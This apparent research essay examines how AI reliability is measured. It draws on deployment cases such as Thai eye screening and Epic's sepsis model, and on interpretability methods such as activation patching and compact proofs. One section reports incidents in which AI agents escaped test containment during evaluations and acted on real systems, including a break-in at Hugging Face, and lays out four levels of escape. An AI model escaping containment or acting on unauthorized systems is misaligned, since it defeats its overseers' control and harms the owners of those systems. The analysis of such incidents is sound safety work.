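A large training set does not make these questions unimportant. Salaudeen, in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, objects to researchers' tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. Taori and colleagues' results give that assumption only weak support, since more data usually helped a little and sometimes not at all.

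A user deciding whether to rely on a model often doesn't need to know what was in its training data. A random sample of labeled cases from the conditions of use measures reliability directly, whether or not the training data included similar cases. The sampled cases must be new, since the model may have memorized the answers to old ones. Hoeffding's inequality then applies as it did to the original test set, as long as new cases keep coming from the same source. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that they may not for interactive systems, because what people ask depends partly on the model's earlier answers. A sample taken before release can't include requests that people will make only because the model is in use.

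## Evidence from deployed systems

Every test described so far replaces the conditions of use with something easier to study, such as altered photographs or X-rays from a second hospital, and therefore requires an argument that the substitute is close enough. Reliability is defined by the conditions of use, so measuring it directly requires records of that use with the outputs checked against the right answers, and most organizations have much poorer records.

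Suppose a hospital's model gives 1,000 outputs in a year and 100 of them are wrong. Doctors correct 80 of the errors, the other 20 affect patients, and staff report five of those. Dividing the five reported failures by the 1,000 outputs gives a failure rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 10%. If nobody counted the outputs, the hospital cannot calculate a rate from its incident file. The low figure also depends on the doctors, who may check less carefully once they trust the model. If the vendor replaced the model in June, some of the five failures came from a version no longer in use.

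Failures outside hospitals also come to light by chance. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, mention a report Deloitte Australia wrote for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently from an AI system. These errors were found because somebody checked the report, and nobody knows how many similar reports went unchecked.

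### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, so its health ministry was interested in a Google system that grades photographs of the retina.

The system had already performed well on a population that was not in its training data. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, ran it on images from 13 health regions in Thailand's national screening program. It detected 97% of the images that called for a referral and correctly cleared 96% of the others. The local graders detected 74% and correctly cleared 98%.

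Two choices in the study made these figures look better. The specialists who set the reference answers mainly reviewed images on which the system and the local grader disagreed, so they could miss errors that both had made. When the researchers adjusted for this, the system's detection rate fell to 86% and the graders' to 61%. The researchers also excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images, about 15%, because the system, the local grader or both had judged them ungradable.

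Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse recalled screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

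The earlier test did not cover photographs taken hurriedly in dim rooms, or what happens to patients whose photographs are rejected. The rejection rate was similar to the 15% of images that the researchers had set aside, but a clinic still has to care for the patients whose images are rejected. A perturbation test could have given some warning. If the developers had darkened and blurred their test images and counted rejections as well as wrong grades, they would probably have seen rejections rise.

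None of this shows that the system graded the accepted images badly. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 Thai patients, in a study where specialists also checked every image as a precaution. The researchers' remedy in the clinics also did not change the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that they changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records, instead of every such patient being referred automatically.

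### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. More than half of American health systems use records software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

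*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital system and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. An alert raised a patient's probability of sepsis only from 7% to about 12%. The model caught just 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

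Epic's own test of its sepsis model did not check whether alerts came early enough to help. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could do well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, just as a network could detect a collapsed lung from the tube used to treat it. The Michigan researchers discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted, because they could no longer help. Adding noise to patients' vital signs would not have exposed this problem, because the problem was what Epic counted as a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two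 sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

A single hospital system can also be unrepresentative. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the original model with its 2022 replacement in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Using another definition of sepsis, they found AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 for the original and 0.82 to 0.92 for the replacement. At one site, the original did about as well as Epic had said it would.

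The new version of the Epic sepsis model is clearly better than the old one, but a hospital can't simply copy another hospital's alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory, in Georgia, at 37, so Emory's threshold would have missed many more cases at Michigan. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis before the new version could give a dependable score, which it can't do in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the full number there. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one, so a statement about "the Epic sepsis model" needs to specify the version.

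### When using a model changes the data

If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert looks like a mistake. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for cases where using a model changes the data it predicts. The data then come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model's parameters, θ.

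An invented example shows how treatment affects a model's score. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would fall ill without treatment. The model raises an alert for 100 patients, 60 of whom would otherwise fall ill. Doctors treat everyone with an alert, and the treatment prevents half of those 60 illnesses.

| | Without treatment | As recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert who fall ill | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
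| All patients who fall ill | 100 | 70 |
| Share of illnesses that had an alert | 60% | 43% |

The model is exactly as good as before, yet both its scores have dropped. With a perfect treatment they would drop to zero. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that a hospital could abandon a good model for this reason. Their correction adds back the illnesses that the model's use prevented:

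true share of correct alerts = recorded share + (prevented illnesses ÷ alerts).

In the example, this is 0.30 + 30/100 = 0.60. The formula recovered the true scores in simulations, but a real hospital has to estimate how many illnesses it prevented. To do so, it must assume that no unmeasured factor affected both who got treatment and who fell ill, and it can't test that assumption from its records. Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would remove the need for the assumption but might harm those patients.

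Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, and so cause the case to be labelled sepsis. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which is some evidence against this effect.

Retraining on the new data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a ward forecasts how many of its patients will fall, and staff take more care when the forecast is high, so that the rate of falls is 12% minus half the forecast. A forecast of 12% leads to a rate of 6%. If the ward then forecasts 6%, staff take less care and the rate rises to 9%. Using each rate as the next forecast gives 7.5%, then 8.25%, and eventually settles at 8%, where the forecast matches the rate. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated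 retraining converges like this when the model's predictions affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions. If each extra percentage point in the ward's forecast lowered the rate by more than one point, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. Even an accurate forecast isn't always the best one to issue, since a forecast above 8% would have prevented more falls.

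### Defining failure, conditions and expiry

Bridge and aircraft engineers have long had a stricter notion of reliability, which Rabanser and colleagues summarize as how likely a system is to do its job without failing, over a stated length of time and in stated conditions. Pan and colleagues, who come from that tradition, apply this notion to AI systems and accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The envelope covers the system's users, inputs and tools, and the changes and attacks to expect.

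A usable definition of failure has to limit how often a system may decline to answer. Pan and colleagues want to count it as a success when a generative system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person, which is sensible for a system that might otherwise invent an answer. But the same rule would count every photograph rejected in the Thai clinics as a success, including the ones that made a healthy patient miss a day's work.

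The evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts tested again when someone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it searches. Suppose a model has had 3,000 uses without a failure but was changed after the first 2,000. Only the last 1,000 uses concern the current version, so by the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. An unchanged model can go out of date too. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients, treatments and methods of measurement all change over time.

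### Failures per mile

Pan and colleagues use self-driving cars to show why a count of failures means little without a count of use. Companies that test such cars in California have to report disengagements, meaning occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. The data run from December 2017 to November 2019, so they illustrate the method and not the state of the cars today. (The mileages here follow from the other two columns.)

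| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,700,000 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,280,000 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many and a rate seven times as high.

Pan and colleagues also asked whether disengagement rates were falling. Cruise's fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's fell by 2%, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change after allowing for extra variation in its monthly counts. Those counts varied about twice as much as expected under a standard Poisson model, which treats disengagements as independent events, perhaps because the mix of routes or cars changed. Without that allowance, Waymo's trend would look like a real but weak improvement.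 The researchers recommend that a company in this position keep monitoring rather than report progress.

Even the rate of disengagements per mile is an imperfect measure of safety. A disengagement isn't a crash, and the records leave out any dangerous moment when nobody took over. A company with cautious test drivers, or one that tests on difficult streets, could have a high rate even if its car is good.

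### Incidents with AI agents

Agents do not yet have an equivalent of the mileage records. Rabanser and colleagues note that there is no fixed distribution of requests over which to calculate an agent's failure rate, and that its working conditions shift as software, data and users change. They see this as a reason to develop better definitions over time. Pan and colleagues think existing statistical methods would work if somebody logged each failure with the hours worked or the number of tool calls, but they know of no public logs of this kind from real use.

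The available evidence is a growing set of incident reports. In July 2026, an agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a model evaluation by OpenAI. At the end of that month, Anthropic reported three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Pan and colleagues cite these among cases where agents affected real systems after getting past their containment or using a network connection that testers had left open.

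An agent's escape from a test environment can be traced through four levels: the agent finds a way out, it continues past the boundary of the test, it acts on systems that nobody authorized it to touch, and the people running the evaluation do not supervise it well enough. Rewording the agent's instructions or breaking its tools might reveal something about the first two levels, but would not test the supervision.

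Even one of these reports is enough to show that such failures can happen. The reports don't show how often, because nobody has published how many comparable runs ended without trouble. The testers had also reduced or switched off ordinary safeguards, so a failure rate from these evaluations would not apply to an agent that runs with those safeguards, such as one that books flights.

### What regulators ask for

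Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings or from interaction with people. For systems that keep learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which is one form of performative prediction.

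These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, delays them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The article names some kinds of attack, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data, but does not specify which perturbations count. Its reference to a system's surroundings would cover a badly lit clinic, for instance, but it sets no threshold for how dark a photograph the provider's system has to handle.

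The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. The framework describes a four-stage method in which an organization states its objectives, builds an assessment to suit them, carries out the measurements and examines the results. It doesn't prescribe perturbations, because it is meant to let each organization design its own tests. NIST had taken the same position in its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation* because systems and testing methods were, in its view, changing too fast for detailed rules.

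This flexibility is justifiable because a list of tests that suits a retinal camera would be useless for an airline's booking agent. But it lets the organization that wants to pass the tests choose them. Before the Michigan study, Epic chose its own test, which counted predictions that came too late to help.

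## Mechanistic explanation as a ground for robustness

Tests and deployment records cover only conditions that somebody has already tried. A hospital about to buy a new scanner wants to know how the model will behave in conditions it hasn't been tested in, and understanding how the model works might help predict that. Similarly, a mechanic who understands a car's cooling system can predict that plain water in the radiator will freeze in a hard winter.

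### Parts, activities and organization

A mechanism is a set of parts that produce a phenomenon through what each part does and how they fit together. This is roughly the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). In *Thinking about mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) also required the changes a mechanism produces to be regular, but later philosophers dropped this condition to allow for mechanisms that work only once.

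The encyclopedia's example is the greenhouse effect. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb it. Someone who knows this can estimate what more carbon dioxide will do, even at a concentration that nobody has observed, whereas someone with only a table of past concentrations and temperatures must assume that the trend continues.

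Knowledge of the parts should carry over to some new conditions if, as Woodward (1997) argued in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, explanations must use invariant generalizations. These stay true under certain sorts of changes, though not necessarily all. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until a heavy enough weight deforms it, but the rule still explains what happens with light weights. A claim of invariance, like a robustness claim, must therefore specify the range of conditions it covers.

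In 2002 Woodward set out three conditions for mechanisms. The rule for each part must hold under intervention, it must be possible to change one part's rule without changing the others, and together the rules must show how the whole would respond to changes in its parts. If a mechanism meets these conditions, its behavior should persist in a new setting as long as the parts still work and are connected in the same way. Single neurons in a network meet the conditions trivially, because each follows a fixed formula. It is harder to find a description that meets them and is short enough for a person to use.

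The hypothetical classifier that reads a hospital marker is easy to describe mechanistically. One part detects the marker and another turns it into a diagnosis. Anyone who knew this could predict that the classifier would still work under pixel noise but fail at a hospital where the markers are unrelated to disease. To predict failure at a particular hospital, they would also need to know how it uses its markers.

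### The extrapolator's circle

Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book in which the philosopher Daniel Steel named the general problem. Toxicologists study rats because they can't ethically give people a suspected poison. To apply the results to people, they must know that rats and people are similar in the ways that matter. But it seems they could know this only if they already knew what the substance does to people, in which case they wouldn't need the rats.

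One response is to assume that the two species are similar unless there is reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that, oddly, this makes the extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about either species.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, which *Models and mechanisms* also proposes. Researchers learn the stages of a process in the animal, then compare it with the human process only at stages where a difference is likely and would affect the result. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons from molds, caused cancer in rats but not in mice. The first phase of metabolism was similar in mice, rats and humans, but only mice detoxified the poison very effectively in the second. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without running the experiment on people.

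A developer who moves a model to a second hospital has an advantage over the toxicologist, because the weights stay the same and the developer can record everything that happens inside the network. The developer can run unlabeled scans from the second hospital to check whether the same parts still respond in the same way. This resolves only half of the circularity, because recordings of the network cannot show whether the feature it detects still indicates disease in the new patients. Labeled scans could show that, but with enough of them the developer could measure accuracy directly and would not need the mechanism.

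### Intervening on a network

The developer first has to find the parts, and watching the network is not enough. As the pathology model showed, a network can encode which hospital an image came from without basing its diagnoses on it. Researchers therefore change something inside the network and see whether the output changes. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe three common ways to replace a component's activation, which is the set of numbers it passes on:

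- zero ablation replaces it with zeros;
- mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset;
- interchange ablation replaces it with the activation that the same component had on a different input.

Zero ablation is the simplest form of ablation, but a component may never output zeros in normal use. If the network fails after the ablation, the cause could be the unfamiliar input to later layers rather than the loss of the component's contribution.

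Interchange ablation is the basis of activation patching. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate it on a network that identifies sounds from spectrograms, pictures of a sound's pitches over time. The network is 88% accurate on test recordings.

1. They give it a recording of a vacuum cleaner, which it identifies correctly, and save the activations.
2. They give it a recording of rain, which it also identifies correctly. Its score for "vacuum cleaner" is 0.002.
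3. They run the rain recording again, but replace the output of one module in the first layer with the output saved from the vacuum cleaner.
4. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rises to 7.753, and the network now answers "vacuum cleaner".
5. They repeat this for the corresponding module in each layer, one at a time. Patching any of the first three is enough to change the answer.

Cirillo and colleagues conclude that the early layers are causally responsible for the answer. Their experiment shows that those layers carry enough information to change the answer, but not what that information is, because the two recordings differ in almost every respect. To learn whether a network depends on a particular cue, researchers need two inputs that differ only in that cue, as when DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays.

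Interchange interventions can also test a whole proposed algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks certain neurons store the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies those neurons' activations from the second run into the first. If the proposal is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network stores the sum somewhere else, it will probably still answer 6. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct.

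Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance under distribution shift as a limitation of these methods, which makes it harder to use them to support claims about new conditions. If researchers have checked an explanation only on ordinary scans, they are still generalizing from ordinary scans when they apply it to other kinds.

### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give one of the most complete explanations of a trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do clock arithmetic. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Their clock has 113 positions numbered from 0, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it soon memorized those pairs but did badly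 on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

By studying the weights and activations, they found that the finished network adds numbers by rotation:

1. It turns each input a into a point on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It does this on five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two inputs with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine. This is the same as rotating by one angle and then by the other.
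3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is right and is smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up the results from the five circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

One circle would be enough in theory, but the margin would be tiny. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.9985, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. If all five circles count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right one.

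Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with the formulas it predicted. The loss, a measure of error, rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of what the network was doing did not help. These are severe tests, since a network that worked some other way would almost certainly have failed them.

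The researchers could test the finished network on every pair, so they didn't need the explanation to show that it was reliable. The explanation was more informative about the earlier stages of training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rotation mechanism was forming while the loss on new pairs stayed high. That loss fell only in the next phase, as training removed the memorized answers. Someone who found the rotation mechanism after 9,000 passes and concluded that the network was reliable would have been wrong. To support reliability, an explanation has to show that a good mechanism exists and that nothing else in the network overrides it.

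The researchers could track the mechanism as it formed only because they already knew which five frequencies the finished network would use. They also say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures are specific to this task.

### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

Knowing a network's mechanism can provide information about the network that randomized smoothing lacks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such knowledge in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove how accurate a network is over all its possible inputs.

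Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. They all worked in roughly the same way, giving each number a weight and copying the number with the most weight to the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a single 40 outweighs three 39s together.

The obvious way to prove accuracy is to try all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million), but knowing how the network is built allows a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues proved that for this kind of network, correct answers on simple sequences guarantee correct answers on more varied ones. For example, to cover the sequence 12, 7, 40, 23, it is enough to check sequences made from 40, 23 and 12 and sequences made from 40, 23 and 7. The order of the numbers hardly affects the network, so the proof assumes the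 worst order instead of trying them all. Even shorter proofs replace the table of weights with the rule that larger numbers get more weight, and assume that whatever the rule leaves out has the worst possible effect.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simple sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
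| Also use the rule about weights | 70.2% | 2 million |

The networks are the same in every row. The guarantee falls because shorter proofs discard more detail, and without a good way to handle what they discard, some shorter proofs guarantee almost nothing.

A mistaken explanation produces a weak guarantee here rather than a false one, because the mathematics holds for any weights. The strength of the guarantee therefore also measures how good the explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using it that way. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks whose weights followed the simple rule more closely.

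Such proofs don't yet extend to models that people use. Going by their dimensions, each of these networks has about 8,300 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2. The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. The table of weights is the product of four matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole product has a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee became worthless. In a network with 20 layers, a 10% error in each could multiply to a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, if every error went in the same direction. In practice many would cancel, but proving this requires showing why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of the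 worst, which would give up the guarantee.

The task also has an exact definition of the right answer. Nobody has a formula for which X-rays show pneumonia, so even a perfect proof about a diagnostic network would need a further premise about patients to show that its diagnoses are correct.

### Several explanations of one network

Nanda and colleagues present one algorithm for their network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether only one algorithm would fit a given network, using networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

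They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits, or sub-networks, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had on average about 536 interpretations, in which every neuron performed a logical operation consistent with its activity. They also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the steps of each. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

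XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so it's not surprising that many explanations fit. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, which suggests that richer behavior narrows the choice, and the rotation algorithm had to fit 12,769 pairs. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

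A circuit that can do the job alone may not be the one the network uses, just as an emergency generator that can power a hospital may not be running. A good explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed everything except the five frequencies.

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that it doesn't matter if several explanations survive, provided that they help people predict and control the network. For reliability, the explanations must also agree about the conditions that a user cares about. Suppose one explanation of a diagnostic network is that it relies on the lungs and uses the marker only when the lungs are unclear, and another is that it does the reverse. Both fit every scan on which the lungs and marker point to the same diagnosis, but they make different predictions for a new hospital where the two may conflict.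 The developer can decide between them by swapping the marker on a scan that shows the lungs clearly.

### Carrying an explanation to another model

Developers replace their models often, so an explanation of last year's version is useful only if it also applies to this year's. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for mechanisms in two language models to be the same. They might do the same thing, appear at the same point in training, be in the same place in each model, interact with other parts of the model in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the weights.

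Trott tested two of these possibilities on attention heads that attend to the previous token (a word or part of one). He used Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. In nearly all of them, this kind of attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, and a curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in its strength. The heads' location varied much more. A developer could therefore expect a retrained model to have such a head, but not expect it in the same place. Trott measured which tokens the heads attend to, not what the heads contribute to the output, so even the expectation that such a head will appear is only about behavior inside the network.

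The results for clock arithmetic are mixed. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, learned the same kind of rotation algorithm as the transformer, and confirms this by changing the weights. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms. Simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock, and transformers used far fewer. If the mechanism can vary this much on such a simple task, a developer who retrains a medical model should repeat the analysis as well as the tests.

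### Agreement between explanations

Full analyses like the one of clock arithmetic are rare, and most developers use quicker tools. Besides saliency maps, two popular ones are LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behavior near one input, and SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input features. Usually nobody knows the correct explanation, so it's hard to tell whether a tool has found it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two tests of consistency:

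- Explanatory robustness requires different methods to give the same explanation of the same prediction or model, and different explanations when the predictions or models differ.
- Explanation method robustness requires a single method to give similar explanations of similar cases and different explanations of different ones.

They state both as distances. If X(z) and X̂(z) are two methods' explanations of a case z, the methods agree when d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε, where φ converts the second explanation into the format of the first, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance.

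Agreement alone is not enough, for the reason Wimsatt gave about scientific models. Suppose two kinds of saliency map both tend to highlight sharp edges in any picture. Both will outline the ribs in an X-ray regardless of what the network is using, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The second half of each criterion is meant to catch this. If the methods also outline the ribs for a network with random, untrained weights, the outline can't show what the network learned in training. Schuster and Boge cite a study that ran this check and found most of its saliency maps strikingly similar for trained and untrained networks.

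Popular explanation methods have also failed other criteria. In one study, adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of saliency map even though the network's predictions stayed the same. In other studies, explanations from LIME and SHAP rarely matched.

Schuster and Boge present the criteria as necessary but not sufficient for trust, and they have no data yet on how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct. They also think that consistency is in general the only way to make explanations more trustworthy. This seems too pessimistic, because researchers can also intervene on the feature named in an explanation, or train a network with a known shortcut and check whether the method finds it.

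It is also hard to decide which models count as similar. Schuster and Boge would usually compare the models' output probabilities. But a network that relies on the lungs and one that relies on the marker may give almost identical outputs at the original hospital. Their explanations would then have to be similar to meet the criterion, so a method that correctly told the two networks apart would fail. Schuster and Boge allow that some comparisons may have to take the models' architecture into account, but these two networks could share an architecture. The comparison would need to consider what each network computes, which the explanation was supposed to reveal.

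Hancox-Li (2020) points out in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that models with about the same accuracy can have different explanations. Among such models for predicting who will commit another crime, for example, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. An explanation of one such model may be correct and still reveal little about the pattern in the data. A company could also choose the model whose explanation the public will find most acceptable. Hancox-Li therefore has more confidence in explanations that several good models share, at least when people want to learn about the world and not just about one model.

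### How the model works and how the world works

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a scientist can't learn how the world produces an outcome by combining a reliable model with a faithful explanation. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Assessing them doesn't involve looking at how the world produces the outcome, so even a perfect explanation of a perfect model may not provide that knowledge.

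They support this with three cases. The simplest is that of the Covid networks that used the left/right markers. Faithful explanations included both the markers and the lungs, but did not show which of the two had to do with the disease itself. People knew that from medicine and from how the images had been collected.

Suppose that in every hospital anyone can test, sick patients lie differently from healthy ones. A network that detects position will make the same predictions there as one that detects the disease, so measuring accuracy can't distinguish them. A sick patient lying like a healthy one could reveal the difference, but by assumption the tests include no such patient. Somebody would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone identically, and both require knowledge from outside the model.

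In the last case, there is no bad feature. Two models match the world on every input, but only one works the way the world does. Suppose, for example, that a clerk fills in a table of sums modulo 113 by adding each pair of numbers and subtracting 113 whenever the result is 113 or more. A network could reproduce the whole table by rotation, and a faithful explanation of the network would then be a false account of what the clerk did. A scientist whose model happened to match the clerk's method would have a true belief about that method, but only by luck, because the evidence would look just as good if the model used rotation.

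Oh and Jin accept that an explanation may describe the world correctly if a scientist builds the right structure into the model from the start, but they point out that the structure then came from the scientist's assumptions and not from the model. They conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses, which scientists must support with other theories or experiments. The argument seems correct, and it applies to circuits as much as to saliency maps, because a circuit gives a more detailed description of the network, not of the world.

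For a model to keep working in new conditions, its mechanism must still run and the features it uses must still indicate the right answer. The mechanism doesn't have to resemble anything in the patient. A network that recognizes a collapsed lung by the chest tube has learned nothing about how lungs collapse, but it would keep working on a ward where doctors have already treated every such patient with one. A network that mirrored the disease exactly could still fail if a new scanner produced images that its first layers couldn't process. Oh and Jin themselves agree that reliability is enough for someone who only wants predictions.

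A faithful explanation still has a practical use under their argument. The network that reads position would fail once a hospital began positioning all its patients alike, and no earlier test would have revealed the risk. If an explanation identifies position as the feature the network uses, the developer can ask staff at the next hospital how they position their patients, which requires no labeled scans.

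## Behavioural and mechanistic evidence compared

If looking inside a network helps to show where it will fail, it should let researchers predict failures in new conditions better than they could from the outputs alone. Several research groups have tested this on models whose later failures they could count.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model had answered a question correctly when the question came in an unfamiliar form. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and compared three main methods:

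- A confidence score uses the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer.
- An ordinary probe is a small classifier that learns from past right and wrong answers to recognize mistakes from the model's activations, here at the end of the prompt.
- Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model carried out a step that it is known to use when it answers correctly.

In one of their five tasks, the model reads a sentence such as "Alice and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to" and should continue with Alice, the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found an intermediate step that records whether this name came first or second. Suppose the model answers "Alice", the first name. Counterfactual simulation then works as follows:

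1. The researchers save the activations that hold the intermediate step, which should mean "first".
2. They take an earlier question that the model answered correctly, such as one about Carol and David where the right answer was David.
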